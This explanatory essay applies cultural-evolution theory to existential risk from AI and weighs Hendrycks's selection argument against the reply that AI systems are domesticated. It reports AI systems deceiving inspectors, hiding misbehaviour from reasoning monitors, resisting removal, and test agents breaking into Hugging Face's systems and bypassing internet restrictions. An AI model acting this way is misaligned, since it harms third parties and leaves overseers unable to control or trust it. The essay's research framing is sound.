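# Cultural evolution as a framework for managing existential risk from advanced AI

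## What is cultural evolution, and why has it been applied to AI risk?

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, habits, tools and institutions change as people learn them from one another. Culture here means anything that passes between individuals by teaching, imitation or language. *Cultural Evolution*, an encyclopedia entry by Mesoudi (2024), includes beliefs, skills, norms, languages and institutional rules. Researchers in the field treat this learning as a second system of inheritance alongside genes, and they study it with models much like those of population genetics. Since 2023, several authors have applied these ideas to artificial intelligence. They ask whether competition could produce AI systems, or ideas that AI systems spread, that nobody would have chosen and that could do humanity lasting damage.

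### Variation, transmission and selection

Headphones illustrate how cultural evolution works. The people on a morning train wear many different makes (variation). They mostly chose by asking a friend, reading a review or noticing what other passengers wore, rather than by trying every make, so their choices tend to resemble those of earlier buyers (transmission). Some makes attract more imitators than others, perhaps because they sound better or because a famous footballer wears them (selection). After a few years, the mix of makes on the train has changed without anyone planning it.

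A cultural variant is an idea, practice, norm, institution or technology that people can copy and that competes with alternatives. The habit of buying a particular brand is one example. A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves, so the habit of buying a brand that ruins its buyers' hearing still has high fitness if enough people keep buying it.

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. These "Lewontin conditions" are sufficient for natural selection, and none of them refers to genes. However, the difference in fitness must come from the inherited trait. If one product outsells its competitors for a month because a rival's warehouse burned down,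 the difference in sales doesn't come from the product's design.

The conditions are easy to meet. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that web browsers meet them, because browsers differ, each version builds on the last, and users left Internet Explorer for Chrome. Showing that AI systems meet the conditions therefore establishes rather little. It leaves open which traits selection favours and how strongly, and most of the disagreement about AI is over those questions.

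Cultural variants can spread in more ways than genes can. Human genes pass from parent to child, which is called vertical transmission, and culture can spread this way too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) notes that the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, have kept growing despite many defections because the average Hutterite woman has nine children. Oblique transmission is from older people to younger people who are not their children, such as from teacher to pupil. Horizontal transmission is between peers, and it changes a population faster because variants can spread within a generation. Vallinder notes in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* that mass media speed up change further by letting one person reach millions.

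People are also choosy about what and whom they copy. Researchers call these tendencies transmission biases, using "bias" in the statistical sense of non-random, with no implication of fault. Under content bias, sometimes called direct bias, people are attracted by something about the variant itself, such as a tune that is easy to remember. Under success bias, they copy whoever does visibly well at the task. When skill is hard to judge, they fall back on prestige bias and copy whoever others admire, often in matters unrelated to that person's talents. *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Henrich, 2001) gives the example of Americans who would shave their heads because the basketball player Michael Jordan did.

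Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the majority's choice more often than copying at random would produce. Vallinder imagines a buyer who checks five review sites and finds that three recommend the same headphones. A buyer who followed one site at random would choose that pair 60% of the time, so a conformist is someone who chooses it more often than that.

### A model of biased copying

Suppose that in each period everyone in a large population meets one other person at random. A share p already has the variant and keeps it. The remaining 1 − p each have a chance p of meeting somebody who has it, and on such a meeting they switch with probability B, the strength of the bias. The share in the next period is then

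p′ = p + Bp(1 − p)

Suppose 10% of commuters wear a new make, so p = 0.10, and B = 0.20. Of the 90% who don't wear it, one in ten meets a wearer, which is 9% of all commuters. One in five of the people who meet a wearer switches, which is 1.8% of all commuters. The new share is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.118.

As the step repeats, growth speeds up because there are more wearers to meet, then slows once few people remain to convert. Starting from 10%, the make passes 50% of the population on the twelfth step and 90% on the twenty-second. *Model 3*, a lesson in an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, derives the formula this way. Henrich uses the same equation but lets B run from −1 to 1, so a negative B describes a variant people tend to drop.

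Henrich infers biased copying from the shape of adoption curves. More than 3,000 studies have followed the spread of innovations, from hybrid corn in Iowa to the "new math" in schools, and most of the curves are S-shaped. If people learned only from their own trials, the curve would climb fastest at the start. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because many processes produce S-curves, and *Model 3* warns that purely individual learning sometimes does too.

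When people conform to the majority, B depends on how common the variant already is. Henrich writes it as B = b(1 − a) + a(2p − 1), where p is the variant's share, a is the weight that people give to the majority, and b covers everything else, such as the variant's own appeal and the prestige of those who have it. If b = 0.1 and a = 0.2, B is negative until the variant's share reaches 30%, so a mildly attractive new variant dies out if it starts below that level and spreads unaided if it starts above it. Henrich connects such thresholds with the government policy of paying early adopters of a new practice until it can spread on its own, a point often put at 20 to 30% of potential users.

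### Harmful variants and human foresight

B measures only how readily people copy a variant, and no term in the formula measures whether the variant benefits the people who carry it. Biases that helped people on average in ancestral conditions can misfire in new ones. Henrich gives the example of the taste for salty, fatty food.

In Henrich's combined model, where people both copy others and learn from their own trials, experience can fail to correct such mistakes. Suppose a new practice is worse than the old one. In each period, 5% of those without it try it and wrongly conclude that it is better, 15% of those who have it correctly conclude that it is worse, and everyone else gets no clear result. Without biased copying, the practice settles at 25% of the population. With a copying bias of B = 0.5, and people copying as often as they experiment, it settles at about 74%. (These are illustrative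 numbers applied to Henrich's equation.) Experience still reduces the practice's share, but most people get no clear result from their own trials, and meanwhile they copy one another.

The direction of transmission also matters. A norm that stops its carriers from having children tends to die out if it passes only from parent to child, but it can survive if it also passes between peers and gains converts faster than it loses descendants. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* cites demonstrations that transmission from people other than parents can maintain maladaptive traits in this way. A preference for small families may be a real example. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reviews attempts to explain falling birth rates through learning biases, competition between groups and the channels of transmission.

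In the cultural evolution literature, "maladaptive" means bad for reproduction, so having a small family can count as maladaptive even though many people are better off for it. Writers on AI risk usually use "harm" to mean damage to people's lives, freedom or survival, so a result about maladaptive culture doesn't automatically apply to the harms they discuss.

Cultural evolution also differs from genetic evolution because people can see some way ahead. Genetic mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, whereas a cook usually has a reason for changing a recipe and passes on the improved version. The field calls this guided variation. In *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) separate such "agentic" forces, which include both deliberate invention and deliberate choice among existing variants, from the blind forces of copying errors, chance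 and natural selection. Polynesian voyaging would have involved both kinds, since sailors designed their boats deliberately and those with worse designs more often drowned before they could teach anyone.

AI development sits far towards the agentic end, since engineers build every system with some aim in mind. This is a serious reason to doubt that biological analogies apply, but not a decisive one, because foresight only protects against outcomes that the choosers care about. Richerson and colleagues say policy has to escape both blind selection and agentic forces with narrow or short-term goals. They describe policy as a kind of artificial selection that people use against the worst effects of natural selection. They judge its record mixed, since the League of Nations and the United Nations had some, but far from complete, success against war.

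### How the framework reached AI risk

Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that spreads as genes do. The word caught on, but Mesoudi counts memetics, the study of memes, among the attempts that failed to generate a meaningful research programme. The working theory of cultural evolution came from mathematical books by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981 and by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985.

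Boyd and Richerson showed that cultural evolution does not require gene-like units. Critics had objected that ideas blend and change with every retelling, so nothing stays constant long enough for selection to act on. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, restate the answer with a model in which each learner averages the behaviour of two cultural parents and makes errors with variance ε. If V is the variance in behaviour across the population, then after one round of learning V′ = ½(V + ε). Blending halves the existing variation in each generation, but errors add more, so V settles at ε and selection always has variation to act on. This result is relevant to AI because a new model may reuse its predecessor's architecture and training data without being a copy of it. Hendrycks relies on this looser notion of inheritance, in which each version need only resemble the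 one before.

The concept of existential risk comes from philosophy. It means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom treats such risks as an especially severe subset of possible catastrophes. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. A stable worldwide tyranny might be one even if nobody died. Superhuman AI, which here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in most areas of interest, is considered a possible existential risk because it might make decisions that people could neither understand nor reverse.

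Bostrom linked evolution to existential risk in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), arguing that competition among future minds might eliminate what people most value in life even as technology and wealth grew. He suggested that only global coordination could steer the process. The essay had few direct successors until 2023. In March of that year, Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that rivalry between companies and between armed forces would favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power at their expense. Three months later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* repeated the argument for a wider set of dangers. The same year, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, many of them specialists in cultural evolution, described in *Machine Culture* how machines alter the culture that people inherit. By 2024, Mesoudi's encyclopedia entry listed as an open question whether AI amounts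 to a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution.

These authors put the framework to three different uses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Hendrycks treats AI systems themselves as the things under selection. The variants are models, training methods and ways of setting up an AI agent. Companies and users do most of the copying, though AI systems might one day do it too. A trait spreads if it gets a system adopted, and Hendrycks points out that a system can be adopted because it is useful or merely because it seems useful.

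AI can also transmit human culture. In this case the variants are human ideas, and AI affects which ones people encounter. Hendrycks gives the example of social media, where ranking algorithms keep users scrolling and may spread ideas that endanger their lives. AI systems need not evolve for this to happen. A single chatbot that never changed could shift a population's beliefs if enough people consulted it, so such a shift is not evidence that AI systems are becoming selfish.

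Safety practices, such as a test before release or a rule about reporting accidents, are also cultural variants. They spread and last only if companies and governments that could do without them adopt and keep them. Vallinder argues more generally that any attempt to shape the distant future has lasting effects only if the change it makes can survive competition. In the formula, a burdensome precaution may well have a negative B unless a law, a customer or an insurer makes it worth copying. Vallinder allows an exception for measures that lower the risk of extinction in the near term, since averting a catastrophe once can have lasting effects even if the measure later dies out. This exception is limited for AI, because a precaution that every developer has to take with every new model must keep its adopters for as long as anyone builds such models.

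## Does competition select for AI systems that harm people?

Hendrycks (2023) makes the best-known argument that competition selects for AI systems that harm people. It has two main premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's control over which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both hold, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers might still build safe systems, but less scrupulous systems built by others would displace the safe ones.

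### The steps of the argument

Hendrycks expects AI populations to meet the Lewontin conditions without anyone arranging it. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds of system, and developers will base new ones on earlier successes.

The traits that get an AI system adopted or kept need not be good ones. Suppose a company runs two AI systems, one that it can easily switch off and one that its staff have built into payroll, scheduling and customer service. If the budget shrinks, the company will find it easier to retire the first. Over many such decisions, systems that are hard to remove become more common, even if the systems have no goal of surviving and managers would prefer systems they could easily remove.

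Competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. In Hendrycks's example, a company gives an AI system detailed instructions for making advertisements. After a year of successful ads, the company finds it cheaper to ask for another campaign like the last one, and it eventually stops checking the results closely. A rival that keeps checking has to pay for it. Rules of conduct can also be a disadvantage. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it tends to win when enforcement is weak.

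Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that this has already begun. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could work out its strategy by reading its code. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had abilities that their developers discovered only after release. At each step, developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance.

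That history shows what developers will give up, but it's weaker evidence about selfishness. Deep Blue was safe mainly because it could only play chess, and a more capable system would have carried more risk no matter how its engineers built it.

### Selfishness without motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread its own information at the expense of others, even if the system doesn't intend this. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs gets to mate with their mother sooner, so the tendency to kill cubs spreads. This broad definition also covers an AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody unemployed, one that keeps itself running by pleading with its user not to turn it off, and one that is generous to other AI systems but not to people.

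This broad definition makes the premise easier to accept but the conclusion less informative. A mother's care for her child is selfish in this sense because it spreads her genes, even though she may love the child for its own sake. Similarly, if people mostly copied AI systems that really cared about human welfare, that concern would count as selfish even though it would be good for us. To get from "selection favours what spreads" to "selection favours what harms us", Hendrycks has to show that helping people won't help AI systems spread. He goes through the main ways evolution produces cooperation and argues that each fails between AI systems and people.

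One reason animals cooperate is reciprocity. An animal may help another that will later return the favour, or help in public and earn a reputation that brings help from others. This works only while each side has something the other needs. Hendrycks thinks AI systems far more capable than people would gain little by trading with us, much as people gain little by cooperating with ravens.

Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives. A gene for helping can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the chance that the relative carries the same gene, exceeds the helper's loss. AI systems have far more in common with one another than with people, so kin selection would tend to make them favour their own kind. Group selection has a similar drawback, because it would favour cooperation with people only if groups of AI systems that included people outperformed groups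 that left them out.

Hendrycks also argues that counting on more intelligent systems to be more moral requires three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people when AI systems apply them, and that the systems would act on them. Any of these might be true, but he thinks it would be reckless to stake humanity's future on all three. He has more hope for incentives, consciences built into AI systems, and institutions, all of which people would have to create.

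Lo and Zhao (2026) tested the claim about reciprocity more carefully in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They modelled populations of AI systems in which helping people takes resources that a system could have used to copy itself. If the help merely makes humanity richer, every AI lineage benefits, including those that didn't help, and the helpful lineages become less common. But copies of one system share the same weights (the numbers that training produces) and the same infrastructure, so they are liable to fail together. If people repair the helpful systems first after such a failure, helping gives a system some protection in return for the resources it gave up.

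In one of their examples, each generation has a 5% chance of a shared failure, and a system that helps people gives up 10% of its growth in normal times. If people always identify the helpful systems correctly and no system can repair itself, selection settles on a lineage that behaves helpfully half the time. So reciprocity can do more to sustain helpful behavior than Hendrycks allows, although the model supports his condition that AI systems must still need people. It also requires people to direct their help accurately. That takes effort, and people who make no effort still share in the benefits.

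### How fast selection works

Suppose that in every round of copying, the systems with some trait leave 1 + s copies for each copy that their competitors leave, where s is the trait's advantage. If the trait starts at 1% of the population, there is 1 system with it for every 99 without. Each round multiplies that ratio by 1 + s, and the trait reaches half the population when the ratio is 1 to 1. The number of rounds, n, therefore satisfies

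(1 + s)ⁿ = 99, or n = ln 99 / ln(1 + s)

With a 10% advantage this gives 48.2, so the trait passes half the population on round 49. With a 50% advantage that happens on round 12, and with a 1% advantage on round 462. The trait's initial rarity matters much less, since starting at 0.1% instead of 1% adds only 24 rounds at a 10% advantage. Lo and Zhao find the same relationship when luck also plays a part. The expected wait is at least the logarithm of the initial disadvantage, divided by the difference in growth rates.

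A larger advantage also gives people less warning. If nobody notices an unwelcome trait until a tenth of systems have it, the trait will reach half of them in 23 rounds with a 10% advantage, or in six with a 50% advantage.

How many years this takes depends on what counts as a round. Forty-nine rounds take about half a century if each is the yearly release of a new flagship model, but less than a year if each is a weekly software update. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves many times an hour, which would fit an enormous number of generations into a human lifetime.

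However, training currently shapes AI systems faster than competition between finished products does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to improve its score on a training objective. The report adds that selection by developers and users, who discard systems that perform badly after release, could become more relevant. Developers write the training objective, so the speed of training doesn't by itself stop them from choosing a system's traits. Hendrycks's argument needs many rounds of market selection, which happen more slowly. They would speed up if companies began to revise their AI agents continually in response to sales.

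### Darwinian spaces and domestication

The most detailed reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions, but deny that we can predict from this which traits will spread, because the conditions are minimal and very different processes meet them.

They sort those processes using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who calls it a Darwinian space. Each evolving population is placed along several dimensions according to how closely it resembles the textbook case of animals evolving in the wild. Empires differ greatly from that case because they expand and displace one another without having offspring. Most computer viruses do too, because they rarely mutate, although they spread at different rates.

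Some dimensions concern the mechanics of reproduction, such as whether only specialised cells (eggs and sperm in animals) can reproduce. Others are how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Boudry and Friederich think the following dimensions separate AI development most clearly from evolution in the wild.

| Dimension | Textbook Darwinian evolution | AI development |
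|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Small, undirected copying errors and recombination | Unclear, but designers may introduce many of them on purpose |
| Path of inheritance | From one or two parents to offspring | Companies borrow freely from competitors as well as from their own earlier systems |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes wholesale redesign |
| Guidance | None | Engineers plan many changes and people choose which systems to keep |

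They give the most weight to guidance, especially over which systems survive. Even if variation were random, an intelligent selector could steer the result. In their view, Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI systems evolve, then draws conclusions about selfishness that follow only when selection is blind.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that people choose under competitive pressure, so an engineer who picks the more competitive system is carrying out natural selection. Anyone who selected against selfish traits would get a less competitive product, and somebody else would sell the more competitive one. He also warns that it may be too late to select against a system once people depend on it.

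Boudry and Friederich reply with the example of domesticated animals, which they define as animals whose reproduction people control. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all three Lewontin conditions. Yet breeders have made most dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are closer to dogs, because models such as GPT-4 don't produce their own successors and developers still decide what to build and release.

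Domestication in this sense doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army might breed lethal AI systems while keeping full control of their reproduction. Domestication also doesn't remove all unwanted behavior. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, adds that dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding.

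AI systems may be easier to tame than animals because they have no wild ancestors. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that living things have a drive to preserve themselves because they must constantly maintain their bodies, and those that failed to do so died out. He sees no source for such a drive in a language model, which produces text for people and takes its goals from their requests. This is a reasonable case against expecting AI systems to have animal instincts. But it doesn't answer Hendrycks's point about behaviour, because a system that is hard to remove can outlast its rivals without a drive to preserve itself.

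Deception is a harder problem for the comparison with dogs. A dog can't work out what its breeder wants and pretend to comply, whereas an advanced AI system might. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with enough understanding of its situation would try this, but they object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For evolution to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without designers ever noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect that. Their reply applies only to evolutionary explanations. If a flaw in training produced a deceptive system all at once, they would still consider it dangerous, but they wouldn't attribute the danger to Darwinian evolution.

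Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would be dangerous if they began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. The comparison with dogs would then fail, and the systems would have "gone feral", like escaped livestock. After many generations of that competition, they would expect systems that seek dominance and resist shutdown. They can't rule out that someone would start such a competition, deliberately or by accident. Boudry says that reading Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich came to worry less about evolution, though he still worries about other routes to catastrophe.

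### What buyers and developers select for

If AI systems are like domesticated animals, whether they harm people depends largely on what their breeders want and can detect. Boudry is optimistic because customers want safe and accurate products, and when a chatbot encourages suicide, its developer rushes to correct it. He argues that governments have similar preferences, since even a hostile state gains nothing from an AI system that might turn on its makers.

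Boudry and Friederich support this with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive industries with the help of regulation. An airline that neglects safety can lose its passengers, and the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics had expected it to become more dangerous as operators cut costs.

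The paper acknowledges that AI differs from these technologies in two ways. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and its developers understand its workings much less well than engineers understand a reactor. The paper responds to the second point that breeders managed for centuries without knowing any genetics, though it notes that this sometimes went wrong, as when they bred potatoes that turned out to be poisonous.

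I think the aviation comparison also depends on how visible the failures are. Passengers hear about crashes, but the buyer of an AI system may never learn that it flattered him instead of telling him the truth. Hendrycks notes that people who train AI systems by rewarding correct answers are in fact rewarding answers they believe are correct. Selection can therefore favor a system that tells users what they want to hear, even when the people doing the selecting want the truth.

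Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens to a trait that buyers neglect. Each run began with 20 AI agents that used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. Agents started with 1,000 units and left the population when their balance fell below zero. The experimenters replaced each one with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten version of one from the five most profitable survivors.

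In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, the small chunk of text that AI companies usually charge by. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy from 37% to 10%. An agent using 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth, so there was strong pressure to write less. The model solved these problems better when it wrote out its working, but the surviving prompts, one of which described the agent as "a silent calculator", instructed it not to.

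No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so the agents can't have planned this. Rewriting the prompts didn't cause it either. In a third set of runs, where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, but the rise was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that selection for one trait can ruin another that nobody meant to change, but only weak evidence about the real market, where few customers would keep paying for wrong sums. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and didn't test a market that priced both accuracy and tokens. Their result applies best where buyers can see what an answer costs but can't easily check whether it is right.

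Stricter inspection can make the problem worse when the inspectors make mistakes. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI system under a rule that withholds some share of copies from any system judged to be self-serving. The first type serves itself and accepts the penalty when inspectors catch it. The second helps people, which reduces its growth by 10%. The third serves itself but gives up 15% to appear helpful, and the fourth gives up 20% to spread through channels that the inspectors don't control. In their example, the inspectors misjudge 10% of the systems that aren't pretending to be helpful.

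If the penalty is below about 12%, the openly self-serving type grows fastest. Between 12% and 56%, the honest, helpful type does. Above 56%, the pretenders grow fastest, because honest systems sometimes suffer the heavy penalty by mistake and pretenders never do. With a 90% penalty, for example, the honest type keeps 82% of its maximum growth and the pretender keeps 85%. On the same formulas, cutting the inspection error rate to 5% removes the upper limit, so honest systems grow fastest under any penalty above about 11%.

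These numbers are illustrative, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They cite one experimental parallel, in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

Selective breeding by companies and customers changes which traits win, but it doesn't remove the risk that Hendrycks describes. Boudry and Friederich are right that there is little reason to expect it to produce a general drive to dominate. It is more likely to produce systems that please the buyer, cost little to run and pass whatever tests people use. How dangerous these systems are depends on how much their behaviour in tests differs from their behaviour elsewhere.

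### Has competition eroded caution?

Hendrycks's argument also depends on competition making developers less cautious, since they do most of the selecting among AI systems. Events in 2026 provide direct evidence both for and against this effect.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is almost exactly what Hendrycks's premise predicts, because the company had been willing to pause on its own and now would do so only if its rivals were far enough behind.

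Then, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the intrusion. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) said the company had also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, despite its revised policy.

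OpenAI paused work again in September 2026 after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and any use of them with tools. It also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

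Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe. The developer found an unwanted trait and declined to release the model, even though competitors were releasing new ones. This makes it hard to argue that competition always prevents developers from being cautious. But the developer could act only because its tests revealed the problem, and it would have released a model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere.

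OpenAI's pauses are limited evidence, because they followed incidents and the first was short. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its previous flagship, on 3 September, less than a week after resuming the large training run. A visible accident evidently can make a developer more careful for a while. Anthropic's policy change concerned a standing commitment to stop before an accident, regardless of what competitors were doing, which is more demanding.

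It's also hard to know how much each company lost by its decision. The companies themselves gave most of the reasons, and a delay may suit a company whose product isn't ready for other reasons. Hendrycks's argument depends on whether customers and investors later choose a developer that waited or one that didn't. By early October, the pauses of August and September were too recent for anyone to measure that.

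## What changes if AI systems can reproduce without human control?

Developers decide which AI systems to build, copy and retire, much as breeders decide which animals reproduce. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that people could soon lose control of these decisions. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a biologist who co-wrote the influential book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*.

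### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. For example, an AI agent might earn money by repairing websites and pay for its own server. Once it has saved enough, it starts a second agent with slightly rewritten instructions. If those instructions bring in more money, the second agent starts more copies than the first did, and the new instructions spread without anyone deciding that they should.

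Hendrycks argues that market competition amounts to natural selection. Müller and colleagues claim only that several lines of research are each supplying part of what evolution needs. Some programs improve prompts by varying old ones and keeping the best. Others revise their own learning rules, grade their own work or write the code for new software and robots.

The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and decide what gets copied. Engineers have done this since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem and build the next batch from the best ones. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. A small-scale example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody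 sets criteria for success, yet parasites evolve among the programs, followed by parasites of those parasites. Tierra is good evidence of what blind selection does to programs, but the researchers kept it confined, so we can't infer from it that such programs could survive on the open internet.

Boudry and Friederich drew almthe same distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but they found domestication reassuring, and Müller and colleagues think that reassurance is misplaced. Farmers bred cows for traits such as milk yield, which doesn't help a cow escape, whereas developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which might well help them escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a summary from Szathmáry's institute, adds that millennia of breeding made animals easier to control, but breeding for intelligence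 would make AI systems more likely to deceive people and escape.

### Inherited improvements and borrowed code

An AI system could inherit what its predecessor learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at the forge. It could also improve by design instead of relying on random mutations. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) builds these differences into a model in which AI systems direct the design of their own descendants.

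Evolving AI systems could also acquire abilities from unrelated ones. Bacteria can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria instead of evolving the resistance themselves. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could do the same by predicting what abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then finding code that provides them.

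How much faster would this make evolution? Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three mechanisms in a deliberately simple world. In each generation, everyone chooses action a or action b. With probability p, the environment is in a state where only those who chose a reproduce. Otherwise only those who chose b do. A lineage that always chooses a dies out the first time b is the right choice, so the best lineage hedges. Its long-run growth is highest when the fraction f of its members that choose a equals p. Any other lineage loses, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

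R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p = 0.7. A lineage with f = 0.5 loses about 0.082 per generation, and after ten generations it will typically be less than half the size of a lineage with the best behaviour. At f = 0.6 the loss is about 0.022, so halving the error removes roughly three quarters of the loss.

Suppose the environment has changed and most lineages have the wrong f. Under Darwinian evolution, individuals can't change the f they inherit, so the population improves only as lineages that already have a good f become more common. This can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn from experience and pass on what they learned, so the population can improve without a rare lineage having to spread. Under agent-directed evolution, each agent also decides how many variants of itself to try, creates and tests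 them, and continues learning from the best one.

In the model, if learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. Trying more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. On the easiest problems, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100. On hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. The model therefore supports the claim that evolution directed by AI could be much faster than biological evolution, but it doesn't predict unlimited acceleration.

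The result is more worrying when agents test their variants against the wrong standard. Suppose the tests in the example above reward f = 0.5 although 0.7 is best. The agents approach 0.5 and their scores improve, but they keep losing 0.082 per generation. Searching harder only gets them to 0.5 sooner. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real outcomes. But the "correct" behaviour in this model is whatever makes the lineage grow, which may not be what people want.

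### Danger before human-level intelligence

Much discussion of AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Müller and colleagues think the ability to evolve towards greater complexity may be a more important threshold. A rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also argues that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later take some that people need to survive.

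Attempts to remove such a system could make it harder to remove. Suppose one copy in 10,000 can hide from security software. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply until the population is back to its old size. Hidden copies make up about 0.5% of the population after the first clean-up, 20% after the second and 93% after the third. The numbers are invented, but bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. A clean-up therefore needs to be either complete or able to change as quickly as its target.

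The rabies example shows that a replicator needn't be clever to be harmful. It is less helpful on timing, because rabies evolved in living hosts over a very long time and AI systems have no such history. The argument about resources is also missing a step. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without taking anything vital, so something would have to let an evolving AI system grow past the point where people notice and respond.

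### The exchange with Boudry

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry wrote that self-replicating AI would probably appear in the wild some day, but that current research was not close to producing it. PNAS published a shorter version of the essay in July 2026 as a letter called "Domesticated, not feral".

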